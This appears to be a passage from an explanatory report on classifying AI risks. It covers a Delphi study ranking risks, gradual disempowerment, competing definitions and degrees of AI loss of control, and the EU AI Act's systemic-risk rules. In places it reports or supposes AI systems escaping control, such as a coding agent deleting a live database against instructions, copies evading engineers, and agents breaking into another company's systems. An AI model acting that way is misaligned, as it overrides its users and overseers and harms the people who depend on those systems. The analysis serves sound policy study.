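None of the four taxonomies ranks its categories by severity or probability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to rank the repository's 24 subdomains this way with a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own.

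The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including the three below.

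| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
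| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

"Catastrophic" therefore starts at a tenth of Bostrom and Ćirković's reference point for deaths and a hundredth of the one for economic loss. The scale gives a loss of $100 billion the same grade as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, so a risk can reach the top level much more easily through economic loss than through deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas of harm.

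The scale also has a gap just below the catastrophic level for financial loss. After a pilot test, the catastrophic minimum was raised from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI-related risks already seemed to cost more than $10 billion a year, but the level below was left unchanged. If the funds and the bank in the trading example lost $40 billion between them, the loss would have no grade. The $900 billion fall in share prices would be above the minimum, but much of it might be reversed if prices recovered by the evening.

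Experts judged each risk in two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective steps. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
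| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The average severities are almost identical, and an average can hide important differences. Suppose one expert gives the five levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points, from negligible to catastrophic. The average is:

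0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45

Another expert gives 55 points to "substantial" and 45 to "severe":

0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 = 3.45

The two averages are the same, but only one of these experts thinks a catastrophe is possible. For a government concerned with catastrophic risk, the last two columns of the results are more useful than the ranking by average severity.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, which depends partly on how much the risks overlap. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent if the risks were independent, and 10 per cent if they all described the same catastrophe. The risks clearly overlap, since AI that helps someone build a biological weapon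 could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

The absolute figures are probably too high. Even with mitigations, every risk was given at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, including exposing users to toxic content. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put some in each. Experts who agree to rate AI risks may also worry about them more than other experts do, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. They add that the study's figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but a gap that size could mean 10 per cent in the study and 1 per cent on a platform.

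The comparisons between risks are more trustworthy, though small differences mean little. Besides the three risks with at least 11 per cent in the last column, environmental harm and a combined category for inequality and unemployment stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations, although environmental harm had the fewest raters. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists.

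The panel agreed more about responsibility. For most risks, it considered the developers of general-purpose models and the bodies that govern them most responsible, and users and the general public most vulnerable.

### Harm without an event

Power centralization and inequality rank high in the Delphi study, yet neither requires an accident or an attack. Critch and Russell compare such harms to small amounts of lead in food, which do no noticeable damage in a single meal but can damage a population's mental health over years. Uuk and colleagues also concluded that systemic risks from AI tend to be cumulative.

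In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the familiar scenario in which a very capable system causes a sudden catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic disruption, that weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock that the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, listing moderate harms separately can understate the danger, because each makes the others worse.

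*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that requires neither a final shock nor an AI system seizing power. As Saeri and colleagues summarise the argument, economies, states and cultures have always needed people's labour, thinking and consent. This gives people influence even where they have few formal rights, because workers can strike and customers can leave. If AI replaces people in these roles, this influence may weaken. For example, a government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies has one less reason to keep its citizens educated and content.

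Critch and Russell had told a similar story in 2023. In it, companies automate their management because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper. Automated companies then prefer to trade with each other, until a group of them can mine, build, transport and repair without humans. Living standards rise at first. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the factories and cannot easily shut them down.

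A serious objection is that people would notice and respond. They would still own the companies and be able to vote, and AI advisers might help them understand what was happening and organise against it. But in the story some people do notice and cannot agree when or how to stop. A company that keeps its human managers falls behind, and a country that restricts automation may fear the same.

Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments pay close attention to them because they vote. Political rights may therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and want the system to last. History can't settle the disagreement, because no society has yet tested whether voting rights would survive if almost everybody were economically unnecessary.

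Critics can also object that the theory is hard to refute, because almost any change in work or politics could look like a step towards disempowerment. Its supporters could answer by naming measurements in advance, such as the share of national income that goes to wages, or the share of public decisions that an official can overturn. If these held steady while AI became much more capable, the theory would look weaker.

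Finally, gradual disempowerment may not need a separate category. It combines unemployment, concentrated power and dependence on AI, which most taxonomies already list, and counting them again could inflate the total. The best reason to list it separately is the claim that these changes reinforce each other. For example, job losses could reduce workers' political influence, leading to weaker labour laws that make it easier to replace more workers. An analyst who studied only employment would not see why job losses were speeding up.

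Slow harms can be hard to classify even in a taxonomy that includes them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mainly Chinese institutions and companies with foreign contributors, has five risk areas. One covers structural risks, whose effects on employment and education build up over time, and another covers catastrophic and existential risks. Gradual disempowerment would belong to both. The report recommends long-term monitoring and early adjustment for effects that accumulate, but tests before deployment and capability thresholds set in advance for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. Testing a single model before release would reveal little about a change that depends on how millions of people and companies use AI over decades. Monitoring suits it better, but only if governments decide beforehand which measurements would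 make them act.

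## Degrees of loss of control

Researchers and legislators who list AI risks usually include loss of control, but they disagree about how much control people must lose, and for how long, for the term to apply. Some definitions cover a coding agent that ignores one instruction, while others cover only systems that people may never bring back under control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (November 2025) wrote the *Loss of Control Playbook* for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The playbook compares existing definitions and then proposes three degrees of severity.

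### Definitions that disagree

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models uses "loss of control" for the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used the term more narrowly, for cases in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

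One of Apollo's examples is a coding agent that wiped a company's live database in 2025 although its user had told it not to change anything. The event fits the EU code's definition, if read literally, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it doesn't fit the 2025 report's definition because people regained control easily.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU code was meant to cover such small events. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and it describes systemic risks as having a significant impact on the EU market and being able to spread widely. Neither description fits the deletion of one database. The argument is good because it rests on the code's own text, though someone who read only the definition could easily miss it.

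Under the revised definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This resolves a question Stix and colleagues had raised about whether the 2025 definition covered cases where people could regain control at enormous expense.

A case can meet one wording and not the other. Suppose the operators of a power grid know that they can remove a disobedient AI system by replacing every controller in the country for $80 billion. This case doesn't meet the 2025 wording, because the operators have a clear path, but it meets the 2026 wording, because that path is extremely costly. In the invented laboratory event, engineers searched for nine days without knowing how to find all the copies. That arguably meets the 2025 wording until they succeed, but it doesn't meet the 2026 wording if the search took only some staff time.

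Both versions remain in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published six months after the 2026 report, keeps the phrase "no clear path".

The broadest definition comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill classes a loss-of-control scenario as one kind of "adverse AI incident". Such scenarios include a system behaving contrary to its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope, pursuing unintended goals or subverting oversight. Harm to humanity appears only in the last item on the list, which covers other unpredictable behaviour. Read literally, the definition includes a chatbot that answers in English after its user asked for French. The bill would have the Department of Energy assess the likelihood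 of loss-of-control scenarios, and a definition this broad could make the serious ones harder to identify. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, showed no action since its referral to a Senate committee on the day of its introduction.

The table applies these definitions to the deleted database and to the invented laboratory and power-grid events.

| Definition | Agent deletes a database | Copies evade engineers for nine days | Grid system rejects commands for four days |
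|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 safety report | No | Probably | Probably |
| 2026 safety report | No | Probably not | Depends on the cost of regaining control |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2026 report's wording concerns the cost of regaining control and doesn't mention the damage a system does in the meantime, so the 600 deaths in the grid event don't determine whether the event counts as loss of control under that report.

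Other definitions make danger part of the concept. Stix and colleagues quote one from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a failure of oversight leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The laboratory event would qualify only if "potentially" covers what the copies might have done. Researchers also disagree about how capable the system must be. Some consider only systems more intelligent than humans, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires just a "sufficiently capable machine". An unnamed policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date".

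### What people lose control of

Stix and colleagues found that the meanings of "loss of control" in other industries vary too much to transfer to AI. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. The loss doesn't have to be permanent, since a pilot who recovers from a stall after ten seconds still lost control. In the nuclear industry, the term can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a missing radioactive source. Stix and colleagues add that other industries have not had to account for a system that might itself drive the loss of control.

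*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of the literature never defines control. It also argues that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. If faulty trading agents jam a stock exchange's computers for a week, the exchange has lost control of its market even though no agent has taken charge of it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows a definition from safety engineering. A controller, such as a thermostat or a hospital pharmacy, observes a process and acts to keep it within safe limits. If the process leaves those limits, control has failed somewhere, perhaps because a sensor gave a false reading or a command arrived too late.

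By this standard, the hospitals with the faulty dosing tool lost control of their dosing overnight, although each could switch the tool off immediately. The event doesn't count as loss of control under the definitions in the EU code and the safety reports, because those definitions concern control of the software, which the hospitals still had.

Barrett and colleagues also describe a disagreement over whether loss of control is itself a harm. Researchers more often treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm, but some count it as a psychological harm regardless of what follows. Whether the laboratory event has any severity depends on which view is used.

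### From 130 works to three degrees

Because the definitions differed, Stix and colleagues looked at how researchers imagine losing control. They reviewed 130 works and kept only scenarios, meaning detailed stories or arguments about how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions, taken from the EU code, the bill, the 2025 safety report and an earlier edition of the Singapore Consensus. Most of the works never used the phrase "loss of control", so the reviewers had to judge which scenarios fitted.

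They then kept the twelve scenarios whose outcomes were specific enough to estimate a cost in dollars. Four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cyberattack, a long economic collapse, and Critch and Russell's email tool, which gradually makes its users anxious.

For half of the scenarios, Stix and colleagues found an existing estimate for the same or a similar disaster. They worked out the rest themselves. For the email tool, they assumed that one more American adult in every hundred would have an anxiety disorder, or 2.74 million people, each with $2,305 a year in extra medical costs:

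2,740,000 × $2,305 ≈ $6.32 billion a year

Each scenario has a position on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system and stopping whatever it has set in motion. Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a proxy for both, because worse disasters tend to cost more and so do longer ones. They convert the cost into a score:

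score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, slightly more than their estimate for human extinction, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points, whether from $1,000 to $10,000 or from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

The lowest boundary comes from a risk assessment that the US government carried out in 2011, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation to $1.4 billion. The scores for that boundary and for a $30 billion disaster are:

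$1.4 billion: 100 × 9.146 ÷ 14.740 ≈ 62

$30 billion: 100 × 10.477 ÷ 14.740 ≈ 71

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation**: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It falls below the $1.4 billion boundary.
- **Bounded loss of control**: an event that causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control**: an event of maximum severity that is permanent, such as human extinction.

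Despite the scale's name, they do not consider a deviation to be loss of control. The deleted database is one of their examples of a deviation. The table gives some of their cost estimates, with scores calculated from the formula.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system copies itself and steals from financial systems | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| Email tool makes its users anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
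| AI systems impose blackouts in the US and the EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Engineered pandemic kills 2 to 2.8 billion people | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

### How well the scale works

Of the twelve scenarios, eight are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't normally use "loss of control" for smaller events. A note to the formula gives $30 billion as the lowest cost, but two scenarios in the paper's appendix cost less than that, though still more than $1.4 billion.

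That inference is fairly weak. The reviewers chose works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that have little reason to describe a low-cost mishap in detail. Another 28 scenarios were left out because their outcomes were too vague to estimate a cost. The result also depends on rough assumptions. If the email tool caused an anxiety disorder in one additional adult in 500 instead of one in 100, its annual cost would be about $1.26 billion, below the boundary.

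The boundary could also be lower. The same US assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. With the same adjustment for inflation, this becomes $140 million, or a score of 55. None of the twelve scenarios would change degree, but an AI fault that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would become a bounded loss of control instead of a deviation.

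A more serious problem is that both axes use the same dollar estimate. Every scenario therefore has the same score for severity and persistence, and all twelve lie on a diagonal line. Consider two invented events:

- An AI system corrupts a national payment network, does $20 billion of damage in an hour, and stops as soon as its operators tell it to.
- Another spreads through company networks and costs $2 billion a year for ten years because nobody can remove it.

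Both cost $20 billion, so both score 70 on each axis, but most people would say only the second is a lasting loss of control. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent. They used one estimate for both because the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence separately, and they think the two are close enough for the twelve cases.

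Even their definition of persistence combines lasting harm with lasting loss of control, and either can occur without the other. In the pandemic scenarios, switching off the AI system would not stop the virus. Conversely, if nobody ever found the last laboratory copy but it did nothing, control over it would be lost permanently with almost no harm, and its persistence score would be close to zero.

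One remedy would be to measure persistence in time, for instance by how long people take to stop the system. The payment network would then score an hour and the company networks ten years. This duration would be hard to estimate for hypothetical events, but investigators could often measure it after a real one.

Putting a price on deaths creates another difficulty. For the deadlier pandemic, Stix and colleagues value a life at $50,000. At that rate, an event that killed 27,000 people and did no other damage would cost $1.35 billion, which is below the boundary for a bounded loss of control, so it would count as a deviation. They surely don't intend this, and a real disaster of this size would have many other costs. But anyone who applied the formula to an actual accident would need a different value for a life or a separate threshold for deaths.

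The middle degree also covers an extremely wide range of harm. The pandemic costs 40,000 times as much as the bank theft and kills at least 200 times as many people as Bostrom and Ćirković's reference point for a global catastrophe, yet both scenarios are classified as "bounded". The word is accurate only in that some people survive and can rebuild. A government would presumably want to treat the two scenarios very differently, and Stix and colleagues expect later research to divide this degree further.

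Economic cost is no longer a useful measure for the most severe losses of control. One source describes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can no longer decide their own future. Stix and colleagues estimated its economic cost as that of extinction, because the source gives extinction as the most likely form. If people instead lived comfortably under AI systems they could never remove, the economic cost might be small or even negative, although the loss of control would be complete.

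Stix and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They call the graph experimental and its boundaries inexact, and suggest that measures of health or wellbeing might work better than money. They found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe, so their upper boundary is only illustrative. Extinction may be overrepresented because its monetary cost is unusually easy to estimate. They don't estimate how likely any scenario is, and they warn that an event can grow from one degree into the next. It may also be impossible to say exactly when people lost control.

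The three degrees are more useful as plain descriptions than as ranges of scores, and *Signals in the Noise* uses them that way. It treats loss of control as a matter of degree, whereas much of the earlier literature assumed that people either controlled a system or did not. A monitoring programme needs these distinctions because the signs of a minor deviation may be quite different from those of a severe event.

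### Active and passive loss

The scale grades outcomes, so it doesn't show how people lost control. The 2026 safety report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. Its chapter on loss of control covers only active loss, while the Singapore Consensus covers both.

For an active loss, according to the 2026 report, three conditions must hold:

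- The system is capable of undermining control.
- It has a tendency to use its abilities that way.
- People deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

The tendency can come from a person's instructions as well as from faulty training. In February 2026 the report judged that current systems lacked the necessary ability, but five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

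A passive loss of control needs no such tendency. Suppose a water company has let an AI system run its reservoirs and treatment works for 15 years, and the engineers who could run them by hand have retired. The system still obeys every command, including the command to stop, but stopping it would leave two million people without safe water within a day. The company can't in practice shut the system down, so a successful test of the off switch would be falsely reassuring.

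Some early evidence suggests that skills fade in this way. The 2026 report cites a study in which clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. This decline in one medical task falls far short of a society being unable to manage without AI, but it shows why passive loss is hard to date, since there was no particular month in which the clinicians became dependent.

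The distinction also affects who should act. A developer can test a model for a tendency to resist shutdown before releasing it, but can't test whether a water company will keep training its engineers. The company and its regulator have to make sure of that. Stix and colleagues leave out gradual disempowerment, the extreme form of passive loss, because they consider it too uncertain for their method.

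### Classes based on the response

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, grades incidents by the response they require. Using the 2026 safety report's definition, he first separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, because a response plan helps only if control can be regained. He then divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally undermines control, and accidental ones. The accidental category is broader than passive loss because it includes not only overdependence but also groups of AI agents that interact too fast for people to oversee.

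Three classes indicate how drastic a response the incident justifies:

| Class | Response that the incident justifies |
|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, affecting at most a single facility such as one data centre |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure |

In Class 2 the response would itself be a catastrophe, because medical care, food and water all depend on the infrastructure. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves this response for cases where people are about to lose control of their future altogether. He admits that the lines between the classes are not sharp.

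The lowest class, Class 0, fits awkwardly with his definition. It includes incidents that a developer can easily stop without outside help, but such incidents would not normally be extremely costly to bring under control. Many Class 0 incidents would seem to fit better under his separate term "sub-LOC", which covers partial failures with a straightforward way back to full control.

The three approaches can be compared by applying them to the same events.

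| Event | Apollo's degree | Active or passive | Gruetzemacher's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a database | Deviation | Neither, under the 2026 report | Sub-LOC |
| Copies evade engineers for nine days | Deviation, if the search is cheap | Active | Class 0 or sub-LOC |
| Grid system rejects commands for four days | Bounded, if the cost exceeds $1.4 billion | Active | Probably Class 1 |
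| Water company cannot manage without its AI system | None until harm occurs | Passive | Accidental, but the class is unclear |

The water company is the hardest case to classify because nothing has gone wrong yet. Apollo's scale applies only to outcomes whose cost can be estimated, and Gruetzemacher's classes cover only incidents that call for a response.

His classes also don't measure harm directly. If an AI system killed 5,000 people in an hour but stopped when its operator disconnected one data centre, the incident could be Class 0, because no wider shutdown would be necessary. The class can depend on a country's preparation too. If a grid system stopped following commands, a country whose power stations can run without AI might need only local measures, while a country with no manual backup might have to shut down much of its network. The same fault could then be Class 0 in the first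 country and Class 2 in the second.

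## The EU AI Act's two classifications

The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, contains two classifications. One grades AI systems by their use. The other puts the most capable general-purpose models in a separate class, whatever people use them for. The definition of loss of control belongs to this second classification and helps determine what some companies must test before they sell a model.

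### Grading by use

Article 5 of the Act prohibits some practices, including building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, and inferring workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The bans have applied since February 2025.

High-risk systems are legal, but they have to meet a long list of requirements. Some systems are high-risk because they are a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess before sale. The invented dosing tool would probably qualify, because EU law treats such software as a medical device.

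A system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas.

| Area | Example of a high-risk use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance from their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in a water supply |
| Education | Deciding who gets into a university |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
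| Essential services | Scoring a person's credit, or deciding who receives a public benefit |
| Law enforcement | Assessing how reliable a piece of evidence is |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge apply the law to a case |

Annex III has no severity threshold. Lawmakers chose areas in which a wrong decision can harm someone's safety, livelihood or rights, so a tool that filters applications for a single job is high-risk even though it is very unlikely to kill anyone. Most other systems are subject to lighter requirements or none. For example, a company that offers a chatbot must normally make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, while a company that offers a spam filter has no comparable duty.

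Article 6 exempts some systems in these eight areas if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must do one of four limited things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
- look for patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing a person's assessment
- prepare material for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a common format could be exempt, but software that ranks candidates could not, because the exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating somebody's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. The provider decides whether its system is exempt and must document its reasons before selling it. A regulator can later overrule that decision, but only if it learns about the system.

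In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and to August 2028 for regulated products. For now, a company can sell a tool that ranks job applicants in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, but it must still obey equality and data-protection law.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The class for general-purpose models depends on the term "systemic risk". Under Article 3, such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that was among the best in 2024 may have ordinary abilities by 2026 without having changed.

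The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", though the Act doesn't quantify "significant". The impact can come from the model's reach, for example if half of Europe's hospitals use it, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A risk can therefore qualify even if it threatens no deaths and involves no single identifiable event.

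Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A flaw that reappears in 500 products fits this part of the definition well.

The word "specific" could exclude the hypothetical trading failure from the definition, even though the harm was enormous and spread quickly. Agents at forty firms relied on the same model, but the flash crash of 2010 happened with much simpler software, so the model's developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models.

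### Which models are in the class

Comparing every new model with the best in the world would be slow, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters, or weights, by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the result is just over the line:

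6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

According to CSET, a model counts as general-purpose at a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. Developers of models between the two thresholds have duties on transparency and copyright but none on systemic risk.

A developer whose model crosses the upper compute threshold must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by criteria that include the number of business users. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This partly addresses Newsom's complaint that a compute threshold misses smaller models, but only if the Commission or the panel identifies them.

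The experts who drafted the accompanying code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be in the class. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and let developers contest the presumption quickly. Otherwise the class would include many models whose abilities are no longer unusual, and officials would have less time for the models whose abilities are.

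### How the code of practice works

The Act requires developers in this class to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives few details on how to meet these requirements. The code of practice, published in its final version on 10 July 2025, provides them.

Companies covered by the Act must comply with it whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for the code, while Meta declined to sign. CSET describes the benefit to signatories as a "presumption of conformity" with the law, but according to the code itself, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

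Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, describe a cycle that a provider repeats until it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The provider begins by identifying them. It must always assess four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that makes it much easier for somebody to build a weapon. Accidents count as well as attacks.
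- Loss of control, in the broad sense quoted in the previous section.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. It lists them under the five kinds of harm in the legal definition, drawing on examples such as major accidents, discrimination, concentrated power and threats to privacy. It then examines each risk's sources and nature. Features such as speed, irreversibility, or the chance for a few people to do disproportionate damage strengthen the case for including a risk. At this stage, the provider can exclude even a serious risk if it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

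For each remaining risk, the provider writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, but the provider can proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

#### Tiers and acceptance

The provider must decide in advance how it will tell whether a risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities, and the provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

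Suppose a provider grades cyber offence by the share of realistic attack tasks that a model completes. Tier A is below 20 per cent, tier B is from 20 to 50 per cent, and tier C is above 50 per cent. The provider has decided to release tier C models only to vetted security firms. A new model completes 42 per cent of the tasks, which looks like tier B. But the code requires a safety margin, because testers may miss some abilities, later improvements may add more, and users may find ways around the safeguards. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the result is:

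42 + 10 = 52

The provider should therefore treat the model as tier C. All the numbers here are invented, since the code doesn't fix any tier or margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risks.

CSET notes that providers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, but sees an advantage in making them choose it early, because they can't quietly relax it to suit a launch. Providers can still amend their frameworks, but Samwald and colleagues require them to record how and why they did so and to give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Officials would see a relaxed tier, but the public might not, because providers have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

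The code also requires the overall systemic risk to be acceptable, which goes further than judging each risk separately. Suppose a provider accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year from each of the four specified risks. If they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about four times as high:

1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.004

Concorde's regulators faced a similar problem and divided a fixed total risk among the possible failures. Under the code, the provider sets both the total and the tiers.

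Providers must complete a full risk assessment at least before putting a model on the market. During development, they run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for risk assessment before any deployment, "internally or externally". The final text still covers development and internal use, but it drops the fixed requirement to assess risk before internal deployment, so a developer could use a model extensively in its own laboratory before completing the full assessment.

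### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The four specified risks remain from a longer list. The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The law firm DLA Piper counted six types of systemic risk in it, including large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

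| Version | Risks on the main list | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, manipulation, discrimination, automated AI research | On the main list |
| Second draft | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of human oversight, manipulation, discrimination | On the main list, if illegal and large-scale |
| Third draft | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | On an optional list |
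| Final text | The same four | An example to consider when looking for further risks |

The drafters moved automated AI research from a separate item to a part of loss of oversight. This makes sense, since research by AI systems might lead to harm but isn't a harm in itself. They also dropped discrimination as a separate item, but didn't move it under another one.

The second draft included it on the grounds that companies that build on a biased model may carry its illegal patterns into many products. This reason closely matches the legal definition's phrase about harm spreading across the value chain. By the third draft, the drafters had decided that risks on the optional list were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and they named data-protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms.

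*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argues that the drafters read "specific to the high-impact capabilities" too narrowly by requiring a risk to come directly from what makes a model more advanced than others. An introductory passage of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of such models. CDT also cites research in which larger models could become more prejudiced against African-American English even as they understood the dialect better.

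That finding suggests that one kind of bias can increase with a model's size, but much weaker models can discriminate too, so the risk isn't confined to frontier models. In the final text, too, a risk's increase with capability counts towards its classification, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

CDT's argument that other laws leave gaps is stronger. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. A developer that sells access to its model but runs no large platform might fall under neither. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups added that the third draft would be a poor basis for future technical standards because it treated fundamental rights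 as background information.

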